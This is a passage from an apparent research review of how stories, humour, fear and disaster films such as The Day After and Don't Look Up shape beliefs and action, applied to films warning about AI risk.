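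Rahmani and colleagues think the real advantage of stories may be that people are more likely to choose them. People enjoy stories more than lectures, so a film might reach people who would never open a report. There is some evidence against the more hopeful idea that people will choose fiction even when it conflicts with their opinions. In *Can Fictional Stories Beat the Congeniality Bias?*, Appel, Gabel and colleagues offered people stories about refugees (1,326 participants) or religious faith (1,316 participants). People preferred stories that matched their views, whether these were labelled as short stories or journalism. The preference appeared for favourable portrayals of refugees or faith but not for unfavourable ones, so it may be weaker for films that portray AI as a danger.

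Wimmer et al. (2026) suggest that plain explanatory text may work better than a story when the content challenges readers' beliefs. In their third experiment, 220 participants chose between the two formats. Those who picked the plain text wanted comprehensive information, while those who picked the story wanted an emotional experience. People who doubt that AI is dangerous may therefore prefer information to a story. But a film can still reach doubters who come for the actors or the special effects, which none of these experiments offered.

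### The same story as fact, fiction or lie

Green and Brock labelled "Murder at the Mall" as a newspaper report for some students and as a short story for others. In a third version they called it a doctor's dream. The label had no consistent effect on transportation, on beliefs or on how much readers liked the characters.

One reason may be that many readers forgot the label. In the experiment with the dream version, 91 of about 270 students were wrong about whether the story was true, even though the source appeared on every page. In the iceberg experiment, Green and Brock therefore made students confirm that they understood the label before they started. Only 11 of 165 then got the label wrong, and the story still had similar effects whether it was labelled fact or fiction.

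That is better evidence, but it doesn't show that labels make no difference. With 84 readers in one group and 81 in the other, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 0.3 standard deviations. A story's average effect is about that size, so the experiment could have missed a label that halved it. In the earlier experiments, a few beliefs did differ between versions among students who remembered the label, usually in favour of the factual one. In Oschatz and Marker's subgroups, the later advantage over plain messages was 0.11 for non-fictional stories and 0.08 for fictional ones, but only four studies used non-fiction, so that comparison is also inconclusive.

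Appel and Maleckar's *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion* tested a harsher label than "fiction". Members of a British online panel read a version of the murder story introduced as non-fiction, as fiction or as a fake, meaning an invented story that its author had passed off as true. A control group read an unrelated story. The study measured how dangerous participants thought psychiatric patients were, on a 7-point scale.

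| Label | Average belief in danger | Difference from control (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction | 4.79 | 0.96 |
| Fiction | 4.94 | 1.12 |
| Fake | 4.46 | 0.59 |
| Unrelated story | 3.90 | – |

Even readers who had been warned of a deception shifted their views considerably towards the story's message. The story had a significantly smaller effect when labelled fake than when labelled fiction. The effects of the fake and non-fiction labels differed only among people who enjoy thinking things through.

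A separate survey of 135 students suggests why fiction can have as much effect as fact. On a 5-point scale, students expected news stories to be much more trustworthy than fiction (4.15 against 2.71), but they expected to become more immersed in fiction (4.23 against 3.50). Fake stories scored lowest on both. Greater immersion may therefore make up for fiction's lower trustworthiness. An AI warning may also suffer less from being called fiction than from being called a lie. Critics who describe AI doom as company marketing are calling it something closer to "fake" than to "fiction".

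The experiments so far give little support to the idea that people discount a message simply because it is fiction. But they tested beliefs that were unusually easy to apply to the real world. A reader can know that the murdered girl never existed and still infer that people sometimes get stabbed in public places. In a film about AI takeover, the invented part is the takeover itself, which has never happened and is the point in dispute. Viewers therefore have a much better reason to dismiss the film's message as "only a story".

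Green and Brock also chose a text that readers could accept as either journalism or fiction. The AI 2027 scenario could also be read either way, but nobody could relabel *The Terminator* as news. The label experiments are therefore more relevant to realistic scenarios than to films like *The Terminator*.

### False claims and the passage of time

Stories that persuade readers even when labelled fiction may also persuade them of false claims. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested this with a 19-page story about a student's kidnapping. Its characters mention 16 supposed facts about the real world. Each reader saw eight true ones and eight false ones, such as the claim that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Half of the readers rated their agreement with such claims immediately after reading, and the other half did so two weeks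 later.

False claims moved readers away from the truth by 0.34 points on a 9-point scale immediately after reading and by 0.61 points two weeks later, compared with people who had read an unrelated story. Appel and Richter call this an absolute sleeper effect, a persuasive effect that grows over time. They propose that readers hold back at first because they know the source is fiction, but later forget the source and remember the claim. Readers' certainty dipped immediately after they read the false claims and seemed to return to about normal two weeks later.

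The evidence that the effect grew is weaker than the evidence for the initial effect. Only 58 people read the kidnapping story, with 29 tested at each time. Agreement with the false claims rose by 0.27 points, but a rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the margin of error at about 0.36, so that rise alone could be due to chance. The published test reached significance partly because agreement with true claims rose slightly over the same period. Appel and Richter didn't check whether readers had forgotten the source.

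Larger collections of studies don't show that persuasion generally grows with time. Oschatz and Marker found that the advantage of stories over plain messages was about the same at follow-up, an average of two months later. Rahmani and colleagues report that effects declined in almost all the studies that measured them both early and late. A film's influence can last for weeks or months, but it would be unwise to expect it to grow.

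The evidence that readers absorb false claims from fiction is much firmer. *Fictional narratives change beliefs* (1999) consistently reproduced an earlier finding that people become more willing to accept statements that characters make in conversation. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use stories to warn the public. If a film about AI takeover raises concern, that isn't evidence that the concern is justified, because an equally gripping film about harmless AI might lower it. Viewers may also absorb false ideas along with true ones, for example that the danger is a robot that hates people.

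True stories can also mislead readers. "Murder at the Mall" describes a real murder, and people who read it became more suspicious of psychiatric patients in general, even though one murder is almost no evidence of how often patients attack strangers. An account of one real chatbot that threatened its user could mislead in the same way. A sober report can mislead too, but it normally states its reasons and figures, so readers can dispute them.

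### Only a joke

Researchers have found clearer signs that people discount a message when it is humorous. Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne (2007) studied comic messages about social issues in *All Joking Aside*. Humour made people like the speaker, and they attended closely to what they found funny and argued with it less, all of which should help persuasion. But they also judged that the message was just a joke and so irrelevant to their real opinion.

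An audience can think a comedian is clever and honest and still decide that the routine was not meant as a serious claim, so using a more credible speaker, the usual remedy for a weak message, may not help. A speaker who stops joking and says plainly which part is serious has a better chance of being taken seriously.

Nabi and her colleagues also found signs of a sleeper effect, in which humorous messages became more persuasive after a delay. The explanation, as with fiction, is that people remember the point but forget that they had dismissed it. This works best for a joke heard in passing. It is less likely with a film like *Don't Look Up*, a satire about scientists nobody listens to, because people who remember the comet probably also remember that the film was a comedy.

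Nathan Walter and colleagues (2018) pooled the experiments on humour and persuasion and found a small positive effect on average, as O'Keefe and Hoeken did. They also found that moderate humour persuaded better than very weak or very strong humour. A possible explanation is that a few jokes win attention and goodwill, while constant jokes make the whole message look unserious.

Humour therefore doesn't usually ruin a message, and there is little support for the fear that any joke about AI risk will make people dismiss it. Still, an average across many topics may underestimate the risk of joking about extinction. Much research on humour comes from advertising, where getting people to like the product is often enough. A warning has to convince people that something is true and serious, which is harder if they think it is "just a joke".

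### Fear that people enjoy

People pay to be frightened by films, though they avoid most frightening things. The psychologist Dolf Zillmann explained part of this with excitation transfer. Suspense speeds up the heart, and because this arousal fades slowly, it intensifies the relief viewers feel when the hero escapes. In *Playing With Fear* (2020), Marc Malmdorf Andersen and colleagues followed 110 visitors through a haunted house and found that enjoyment peaked at a moderate level of fear.

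People enjoy being frightened only when they know they are safe. A visitor to a haunted house who believed the man with the chainsaw was a real murderer would not enjoy the visit. This suggests a conflict within any entertaining warning, because the sense of safety that makes the fear enjoyable also leads viewers to think they have nothing to worry about. High fear scores during a film are therefore weak evidence of concern afterwards, so researchers need to ask viewers about the real risk, preferably some days later.

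A film also rarely keeps its audience in one emotion. Nabi and Melanie Green, the psychologist who developed the idea of transportation, proposed in 2015 that a story's emotional flow, its sequence of shifts between feelings, helps explain its effects. The shifts keep people absorbed, and the later emotions affect what they feel ready to do. Fear draws attention to a threat, but on its own it mainly makes people want to get away. Hope gives them a reason to pursue a better outcome they think is possible. A story that moves from fear to hope could therefore work like a fear appeal that offers a remedy.

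The theory is better developed than the evidence for it. In *Uplifting Fear Appeals*, Nabi and Jessica Gall Myrick (2019) reanalysed two datasets on sun-protection messages. They found that hope, combined with self-efficacy, helped to predict people's intentions even after accounting for fear and the usual judgements of threat and efficacy. But they measured hope rather than inducing it experimentally, so people may have felt more hopeful because they already meant to use sunscreen.

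With sunscreen, people can also base their hope on a specific action. A hopeful film about AI can end with a brilliant engineer finding the off switch and making the world safe, which relieves viewers but leaves them nothing to do. It can also end with the danger still present but ordinary people beginning to force a change. Only this second ending resembles the messages that Nabi and Myrick studied, and a film studio may well prefer the first.

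*Emotion and transportation into fact and fiction* (Sestir, Green and Chatham, 2012) reports two studies, with 92 and 126 participants, in which readers became more absorbed in a story when their mood already matched its tone. A bleak film about AI may therefore absorb anxious viewers more than the cheerful ones whom campaigners most want to worry.

### Dystopian fiction and political violence

Stories can also change what people think is an acceptable response to a threat. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments on dystopian fiction, which depicts oppressive societies like the one in *The Hunger Games*, where the state forces teenagers to fight to the death. In all three, dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence.

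Jones and Paris found no evidence that such stories leave audiences cynical and passive, as many critics expect. Political trust didn't fall, and neither did political efficacy, the sense that citizens can influence what happens. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who worries that films about AI catastrophe will make people give up, though general confidence in politics is not the same as confidence that anyone can control AI.

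Very few people who think violence can be justified will ever act on that attitude, and a young heroine who brings down a dictator makes a better case for rebellion than most real politics does. Even so, the result shows that a dark story can make a particular kind of action look right, as well as changing people's general willingness to act. That action may not be the kind a campaigner has in mind. In *Terminator 2*, the heroes save the world by blowing up the laboratory of the company whose research leads to Skynet. A campaign that uses this imagery to collect signatures is recommending a different response from the one its audience remembers from the film.

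## Audience studies of disaster films

Most experiments on stories use short texts or clips that participants did not choose. In audience studies, researchers question people who watched a whole film, in a cinema or at home, usually because they wanted to. These people are more like the audience an AI film would reach, but because most of them chose to watch, the studies are less reliable for estimating the effect of the film itself. Researchers have studied the audiences of four films about nuclear war and climate change in some detail.

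### *The Day After* (1983)

In the television film *The Day After*, a nuclear war destroys Kansas City, and people in nearby Lawrence struggle through the aftermath. The American network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983, at a tense point in the Cold War. In *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, Overpeck (2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, a record for a television film. Campaigners for a nuclear weapons freeze organised viewing parties because they expected the film to win people over. Conservatives feared that it would, and warned of public hysteria.

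Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient, but the overall reaction was close to depression. People felt more passive about nuclear war, gave themselves a lower chance of surviving one and had less desire to survive it. They also had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Even so, more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially those who had watched the film.

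That combination fits badly with Witte's model, in which people who see a serious threat and no workable response turn away from the subject. Efficacy may have fallen but stayed high enough for people to think acting was worthwhile, or people who have just watched their country's destruction on screen may feel they ought to promise something. Data on intentions alone can't show which explanation is right.

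Fiske, in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, describes a similar gap in the wider public. Most people believed that a nuclear war would be horrific, but they showed little feeling about it and did little to prevent it. Fiske compares ordinary citizens with activists and highlights the salience of the issue and a sense of political efficacy. *The Day After* seems to have made the issue more salient but reduced the sense of efficacy.

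Many of the changes Schofield and Pavelchak found appeared across the whole sample, including people who hadn't watched. They think this is because the publicity reached almost everyone. Self-selection is a smaller problem than usual here, since they compared people with their own earlier answers and found changes even among non-viewers. But because the publicity spread so widely, the study has no unexposed comparison group, and other events in those weeks, such as the arrival of new American missiles in Europe, could also have darkened people's mood. Self-selection matters more for the finding that intentions rose most among viewers, because people already moving towards activism may have been more likely to tune in. In another before-and-after study, published in 1985, Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also treated press coverage and conversation as influences separate from watching.

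In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran random nationwide telephone surveys on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, some before the film and some after it. They found that views of defence and nuclear war barely changed. Support for President Ronald Reagan unexpectedly rose, as support for leaders often does in a crisis. The film may not have caused all of this rise. Straight after it ended, ABC interviewed Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, who told viewers that preventing nuclear war had been the aim of American policy for decades. People surveyed late that evening could have been reacting to Shultz.

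Overpeck reports a George Washington University poll that found no change in support for a nuclear freeze after the film, though this may be the same survey. One reason is that support had little room to grow. By 1982, some polls had already found that about eight in ten Americans supported a freeze. Another reason is that people interpreted the film to fit the opinions they already had. A television news programme followed two families with opposite views on disarmament. Both thought the film opposed nuclear deterrence, but the family who favoured a freeze called it a slap in the face for the complacent, while the other family called it psychological warfare against the American people.

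Crossen and colleagues looked for public action in communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no new mass movement. According to Overpeck, White House operators needed a day to count their calls, and ABC reported about 1,000, mostly favourable. That is one call to ABC for every 100,000 viewers. Hundreds of people attended a candlelit vigil in Lawrence, but the existing freeze movement had organised such events in advance. The hotlines set up for distressed viewers received few calls.

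Later responses are less well recorded. Six months after the broadcast, *The New York Times* spoke to high-school students about it. One planned to vote for the first time, with nuclear weapons as a major consideration, and thought the film had something to do with that. Another said that he and his friends had discussed the film for a few days, grown bored and decided it was a flop.

### What Reagan wrote in his diary

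According to a popular story, the television film *The Day After* changed Reagan's mind and led him to sign an arms treaty with the Soviet Union. Far Out's *The TV movie that changed the course of the Cold War* quotes the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, who believes this. Craig (2023), also titled *The Day After*, argues more carefully that the film was one of several shocks in the autumn of 1983. Soviet forces also shot down a Korean airliner, a suicide bomber killed American marines in Beirut, and Soviet leaders mistook a NATO exercise for a possible attack. By early 1984, Reagan's speeches had become much more conciliatory.

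Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David, the presidential retreat, six weeks before the broadcast. His *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October confirms that the film upset him. He called it very effective and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed", but his reaction was one of "having to do all we can to have a deterrent" and to see that nuclear war never happened. He wrote that he couldn't say whether the film would help the "anti nukes".

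Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, two days before the broadcast, is harder still to reconcile with a conversion. He calls the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and plans for Shultz to use it to show why the government must "keep on doing what we're doing". The entry also shows signs of a softer approach, as Reagan wanted new channels to the Soviets, whom he thought so afraid of attack that somebody should reassure them, but he doesn't connect this idea with the film. He describes a briefing that day on the plan for nuclear war as "a most sobering experience". Craig quotes him comparing such a briefing with the film, but the diary entry doesn't include that comparison.

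Reagan's policy didn't change at once, and he continued to insist on placing new missiles in Europe. According to Overpeck, Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film showed him that nobody could win a nuclear war, and that he ordered faster research on missile defence after realising that some military staff thought such a war could be won. He had announced the missile defence programme eight months before the broadcast. Craig says that Reagan already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and that his staff kept this quiet. The film may have strengthened that wish, but Reagan was only one viewer and faced many crises that autumn, so his case can't isolate the film's effect.

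The diary shows that a viewer can accept a film's warning completely and still choose a remedy that its supporters oppose. For example, a head of government could leave a film about AI takeover convinced that their country must build the most powerful AI first.

### *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004)

In the Hollywood film *The Day After Tomorrow*, global warming shuts down an ocean current in the North Atlantic, and within days a new ice age buries New York. There is some scientific support for the underlying idea, but not for the speed or the sudden deep freeze. Climate scientists worried that audiences would dismiss global warming altogether, while environmental campaigners hoped for a surge of support. The film reached between 70 and 100 million people in its first four months, and researchers in at least three countries studied its effects.

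Anthony Leiserowitz ran nationally representative surveys of Americans the week before *The Day After Tomorrow* opened and again some weeks later. People who had seen the film were more concerned about global warming than people who hadn't, thought several of its effects more likely, and were more willing to act. But the views of the public as a whole hardly changed between the two surveys, because only about a tenth of American adults had seen the film, too few to change the national results much.

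Self-selection could explain at least part of the gap Leiserowitz found between viewers and non-viewers. The European studies avoid this problem because all their respondents had chosen to see the film.

Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, approached people in a cinema in Norwich, England, after they had bought their tickets. In total, 301 people completed both a questionnaire before the film and a nearly identical one straight afterwards. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a 5-point scale, an effect size (d) of roughly 0.2. About 26% of viewers became more concerned, 12% became less concerned and 61% gave the same answer twice. The average was already above 4 before the film, which left little room for it to rise.

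On an 8-point scale, the same viewers' belief that they would experience climate change in their own lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32. The question was about climate change in general, although Lowe and colleagues, and others after them, describe the result as a fall in belief in the likelihood of extreme events. Lowe and colleagues asked about sudden change of the kind shown in the film only afterwards, when viewers' average answer was 4.34, around the middle of the scale. The study therefore doesn't show whether the film made a sudden catastrophe seem more or less likely.

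*Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) was a larger study of the same kind, matching questionnaires that 1,118 people in six German cities completed before and after seeing the film. The researchers had expected the film to make climate change seem more probable and were surprised that it did not.

| Share of German viewers who said that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change is very probable | 41.8% | 25.7% |
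| Climate change is rather or very improbable | 9.0% | 11.4% |
| It is extremely dangerous for humanity | 56.1% | 56.5% |
| It is extremely dangerous for Germany | 22.4% | 32.4% |
| Humanity can partly or absolutely hold it back | 44.7% | 55.1% |

Few viewers became sceptics. The main change was from "very probable" to "rather probable", and the share of viewers choosing "rather probable" rose from 49.2% to 62.9%. Some of the changes must be random, because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. But random changes alone should go up about as often as down, and in the published counts 310 viewers chose a lower probability the second time and only 119 chose a higher one.

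The film also didn't make German viewers fatalistic. It ends with much of the northern hemisphere under ice and includes almost nothing about how to prevent climate change. Yet 82% of viewers thought its main message was that people should save the climate to avoid disaster, and only about 10% thought it meant that nothing could be done. Their belief in humanity's ability to respond rose by ten points, but the share who found it hard to do anything personally hardly changed. The problem is more one of personal efficacy than of collective efficacy, a distinction mostly missing from the fear-appeal studies.

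Neither European study had a comparison group that watched something else, so answering the same questions twice in one evening could have caused some of the changes. In Norwich, concern about biodiversity loss and radioactive waste also rose, although the film was about neither. Lowe and colleagues suggest that viewers connect environmental problems with one another. Viewers might also have guessed what the questionnaire was for and given greener answers, but that wouldn't explain why they rated climate change as less likely.

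A small study from Cambridge provides a partial check. According to Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), Andrew Balmford and his colleagues questioned some cinemagoers before the film and different ones after it. Those who had seen it wanted to spend more of an imaginary $1,000 on reducing greenhouse gases, but they were less likely to understand the science correctly. Because the money was imaginary, the result is better evidence of what viewers intended than of what they would have donated.

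The two larger European studies recruited differently, which affects how far self-selection distorts them. The German researchers invited people to a survey on climate by a climate institute, and 36% of participants gave interest in the subject as a reason for coming. The Norwich team concealed its link to a climate research centre, and only 5% gave an interest in climate or environmental films as a reason, while most had liked the trailer. The questions were worded differently, but the Norwich audience was probably closer to the one that a studio's film about AI would attract. Both groups were asked twice, so self-selection can't easily explain why their answers changed, but it can make the changes a poor guide to how people who stayed at home would respond.

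### Why concern and probability can part

People may worry more about something they think is less likely because their concern also depends on how bad the outcome would be. Suppose a viewer thinks climate change is 80% likely and rates its harm at 4 out of 10, which gives an expected harm of 3.2. If the film lowers the probability to 70% but raises the harm to 6, the expected harm rises to 4.2, so the viewer has good reason to be more worried. These numbers are invented, but the Norwich averages moved in the same directions.

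A second explanation is that the film changes what viewers think the question means. They had associated "climate change" with slow warming, melting ice and trouble in distant countries, and after the film they also associated it with a frozen Manhattan. Reusswig and colleagues suggest that this made some viewers less sure that climate change would happen. They call the idea speculative, but it fits their other results. Viewers who dismissed the film entirely would have had no reason to revise their view of the real climate, but only about 10% of the audience thought it pure fiction, while about 80% thought it exaggerated a sound scientific core.

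Feelings also respond weakly to probability. In a 2001 experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people typically said they would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid losing $20, they would pay $1 at a 1% chance and $18 at a 99% chance, which is much closer to what the odds would justify. A film that makes a catastrophe vivid depicts the kind of outcome that people fear almost as much when it is unlikely as when it is likely.

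In the Norwich discussion groups, one man said that after watching the horror film *28 Days Later*, he had spent about a month wondering how he would protect his family if everyone else in the country turned into a zombie. He presumably didn't think a zombie outbreak had become more likely. He mentioned the experience to explain that *The Day After Tomorrow* had affected him in the same way as any other film.

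If this carries over to AI, a film in which robots seize the world in a weekend could leave people more uneasy about AI but less inclined to say an AI takeover will happen. Whether the film counted as a success would then depend on whether a study measured concern or perceived probability, and the "raises" and "lowers" hypotheses could both be right about the same audience. Researchers therefore need to ask about both, and to describe the event precisely enough that viewers aren't judging the likelihood of the film's version.

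The two reactions may also fade at different speeds. Lowe and colleagues held discussion groups a month after the Norwich screenings. Several participants said their worry had faded as everyday life took over, although one claimed to recycle more. Others had wanted to act but didn't know how, and one complained that the BBC would have ended such a film by telling people what to do. Only 11 people took part, and they may have cared more than average.

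In Germany, Reusswig and colleagues surveyed viewers before the film, straight after it and again about four weeks later. Among the 99 with answers from all three surveys, the number who called climate change "very probable" fell from 48 to 30, then recovered only to 33. Viewers' doubts may therefore last longer than their worry. But the groups were small and answered different questions in different countries, and the German viewers' third interview was by telephone instead of on paper. To settle this, a single study would need to follow both reactions in the same people.

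### *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006)

*An Inconvenient Truth* is a documentary built around former US vice-president Al Gore's slide lecture on global warming. It is a useful comparison with *The Day After Tomorrow* because it covers the same subject but presents real evidence and recommends actions to viewers. Of the films discussed here, it is also the closest precedent for documentaries about AI risk such as *The AI Doc*.

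Jessica Nolan found in a 2010 paper that people who had watched *An Inconvenient Truth* knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned about it and were more willing to reduce their own emissions. A month later, however, their willingness had not reliably led to action. Self-selection can't easily explain this, because viewers who were already interested in the subject should, if anything, have found it easier than most people to follow through.

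In *The Al Gore Effect*, Grant Jacobsen (2011) used sales records to test whether the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* led people to buy carbon offsets. A carbon offset is a payment for a project that cuts emissions elsewhere, such as planting trees, to compensate for one's own. Jacobsen compared purchases in American postal districts within 10 miles of a district where the film was showing with purchases in districts farther away. In the two months after the film's release, purchases in the nearer districts rose by 50% relative to the others.

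The increase is relative to sales in districts far from the cinemas. Suppose two groups of districts each buy 100 offsets before the film. Afterwards, the group near the cinemas buys 165 and the distant group buys 110. Sales near the cinemas have risen by 65%, but the 10% rise elsewhere shows that some of that would have happened anyway. Sales near the cinemas are now 165 / 110 = 1.5 times those elsewhere, a relative increase of 50%.

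This design deals with self-selection better than comparing viewers with non-viewers would, because it counts everyone in a district, whether or not they saw the film. Cinemas may still have chosen to show the film in greener places, where purchases might already have been growing faster, but Jacobsen found that purchases in the two kinds of district followed similar patterns at other times. The most likely cause is therefore the film, together with the publicity and local campaigning around it, although the data can't show how many of the buyers had seen it.

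There was little evidence that the people who bought an offset because of the film bought another a year later. This fits Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding that frightening messages have about twice as much effect on one-time acts as on repeated ones. A campaign could use the weeks after a film's release to collect signatures, but it would need another way to keep regular donors.

Nolan's and Jacobsen's results are compatible, though they seem to disagree about whether the film led to action. Hardly anyone bought carbon offsets in 2006, so a 50% rise could come from a tiny fraction of the audience. If one viewer in 5,000 bought an offset, a follow-up of a few hundred people would almost certainly find none, but nationwide sales records could show a rise. Similarly, if a film about AI led one viewer in 5,000 to write to a representative, an audience of 10 million would produce 2,000 letters,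 which no ordinary audience survey would detect.

The evidence doesn't show that factual films lead to action while disaster films lead only to worry. The studies of *The Day After Tomorrow* relied on what people said, not on sales records, and that film gave its viewers no list of recommended actions. *Lights, camera... action?* (Howell, 2011), a study of another climate film, stresses that people need to believe both that they can do something and that it is worth doing. A documentary can more easily give people that belief, but a drama could too.

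### *Don't Look Up* (2021)

In the Netflix satire *Don't Look Up*, two astronomers discover a comet that will destroy the Earth, and politicians and television hosts laugh at them, ignore them or try to profit from the comet, which stands for climate change. DW's *Don't Look Up* (2022) reports that more people watched the film in a single week than any other Netflix film up to then. This is the best available evidence that a comedy about extinction can reach a large audience.

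Climate communicators disagreed about how *Don't Look Up* would affect its audience. George Marshall, the founder of the charity Climate Outreach, told DW that the comet was a clever device because it let people think about climate change without setting off their usual prejudices. But he also thought the film's president, a caricature of Donald Trump, would alienate conservatives. Edward Maibach, who studies climate communication, wanted films that showed good futures and how to create them. These are informed opinions, but two surveys provide some data on the audience.

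Merry and Payne, in *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,045 people in April and May 2022, about four months after the film's release. Among both Democrats and Republicans, viewers who had been deeply absorbed in the film held stronger pro-environmental attitudes. Merry and Payne take this as a sign that absorption in entertainment can shape opinion.

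The survey took place at one point in time, however, so viewers' existing beliefs could have affected how absorbed they were in the film, rather than the reverse. A person who already despairs of climate politics may well find the film gripping, and a person who thinks the danger exaggerated may feel insulted by it. Green and Brock's finding that earlier beliefs didn't predict absorption is little help here, because their students read about a murder and this audience watched a satire on a partisan dispute. Finding the pattern in both parties doesn't remove the problem either, because Republicans differ on climate change, and those who already worried about it may have enjoyed the film most.

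The other survey, reported in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?* by John Marshall (not the George Marshall whom DW interviewed) and Lu, points to a sharp division by party. It uses more than 2,700 responses collected by Potential Energy, a group that runs climate campaigns. Among people who had watched the film, support for immediate government action on climate change was 1% higher for Democrats, 9% higher for independents and 15% lower for Republicans.

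These figures are imprecise. If 900 of the respondents were independents and a third of them had watched, the margin of error on the difference between viewers and non-viewers would be about 7 percentage points. The 9% rise would be only just distinguishable from zero, and the 1% rise among Democrats would be indistinguishable from it. Most Democrats also already wanted action, so their support could not rise much.

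If the figures compare viewers with non-viewers, self-selection could easily explain the rise among independents, because those who cared about the climate had more reason to watch. It explains the fall among Republicans less well. Republicans who chose a climate satire starring Leonardo DiCaprio, a well-known climate campaigner, were presumably friendlier to climate action than those who avoided it, which should have made viewers look more supportive. The fall, if real, is therefore some evidence of backfire, although some Republicans may have watched because they expected to dislike the film.

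The two surveys' findings on Republicans can both be true because they rest on different comparisons. Merry and Payne's result concerns how absorbed viewers were, whereas Marshall and Lu's concerns viewers as a whole. In a hypothetical case, 20% of Republican viewers love the film and become 10 points more supportive, while the other 80% feel mocked and become 20 points less supportive. Absorbed Republicans would then hold greener views than bored ones, as Merry and Payne found, but Republican viewers would be 14 points less supportive on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20), close to Marshall and Lu's figure.

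The overall effect of such a film would depend on who watched it. If Marshall and Lu's figures are accurate, an audience of 40% Democrats, 35% independents and 25% Republicans would show an average change of −0.2, which is effectively zero. An audience of 50% Democrats, 35% independents and 15% Republicans would show an average gain of 1.4. A satire on AI companies could also divide its audience by party if it ridiculed one party's politicians.

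## Climate message experiments on fear and action

Climate change, like AI catastrophe, is a threat that nobody can escape alone. The fear-appeal experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled had about 110 participants each. Researchers have since tested climate messages on tens of thousands of people at a time, and some of these studies measured letters, donations and effort as well as opinions.

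### The claim that fear makes people disengage

*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009), which has more than 1,200 citations, is the best-known argument against frightening climate messages. It draws on two studies of how people respond to pictures and symbols of climate change. Frightening images caught people's attention but generally didn't make them feel personally involved. The evidence was mostly qualitative and came from small samples. Such evidence is useful for learning why people turn away from a picture of a drowned city, but it can't show how many do, or whether they would have done more about climate change after seeing a milder picture.

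In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed that fear might backfire because many people believe the world is just, orderly and stable. A warning that global warming will ruin innocent lives contradicts that belief, and people can protect the belief by denying the warming.

In Feinberg and Willer's first experiment, 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, rated their scepticism about global warming and their belief in a just world, then read a news article. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Global warming warnings can backfire*, half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and half read one that ended with possible solutions. Those who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming. In the second experiment, 45 participants recruited online unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always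 prevail" or "Often, justice will not prevail". This temporarily strengthened or weakened their belief in a just world, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. Feinberg and Willer report that both experiments supported their explanation.

These samples are very small. A typical frightening message has an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, but the margin of error on a difference between groups is about 0.4 with about 48 people in each group and nearly 0.6 with 22 or 23. The claim also concerns a difference between kinds of people within each group, which is even harder to detect.

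Feinberg and Willer later accepted this criticism. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), they and two colleagues called the original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 participants. The proposal gives good reason to doubt the original result, but doesn't refute it. It also describes that result more narrowly than most people who cite it do. Among people who believed strongly in a just world, a dire message increased scepticism if the problem seemed unsolvable, but reduced it if the message offered a solution. This is close to what Witte's model of threat and efficacy predicts.

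### The 63-country trial

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a megastudy, an experiment that tests many messages at once on the same outcomes. The researchers randomly gave each of 59,440 participants in 63 countries one of 11 short interventions or, for comparison, a passage of literature.

The frightening intervention was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. The others took a variety of approaches:

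- Two asked people to think about the future, either by writing a letter for a child to read one day or by considering their own future selves.
- One made climate change feel closer in place and time.
- Three described other people's views or habits, or invited participants to join in.
- One told participants that scientists agree, and another that collective action works.
- Two appealed to moral values such as purity, or to protecting the participants' way of life.

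| Outcome | Largest average gain over the comparison group | Effect of the frightening message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that climate change is real and serious (0–100) | 2.3 points (making it feel closer) | No average loss |
| Support for climate policies (0–100) | 2.6 points (letter to a child) | No average loss, but a loss among people with low or moderate belief |
| Willingness to share climate information | 12.1 percentage points (frightening message) | Largest gain of all 11 |
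| Tree planting (0–8 pages of work) | None | Fewer pages completed |

The study measured sharing as a stated intention, asking participants whether they would post a tip about how much eating less meat and dairy could cut emissions from food. Those who agreed after reading the frightening message were therefore offering to share practical advice, not the message itself.

Participants had to work to get trees planted. They searched screens of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for one tree for each page they finished. They could stop at any time. About half completed all eight pages and had no room to improve, so an increase in effort was harder to detect than a decrease.

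The frightening message increased willingness to share even among climate sceptics, but it reduced support for climate policies among people whose estimated belief in climate change was below about 65 on the 100-point scale. This is much better evidence of backfire than the just-world experiments provide, although Vlasceanu and colleagues had to estimate what most participants believed before the intervention.

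In a linked study, academics and members of the public predicted how the interventions would affect the American participants. Neither group predicted behaviour (tree planting) more accurately than a simple rule such as "nothing will have any effect". This gives campaigners a reason to be cautious about assuming that a film will move people to act.

### Why one message can increase sharing and reduce effort

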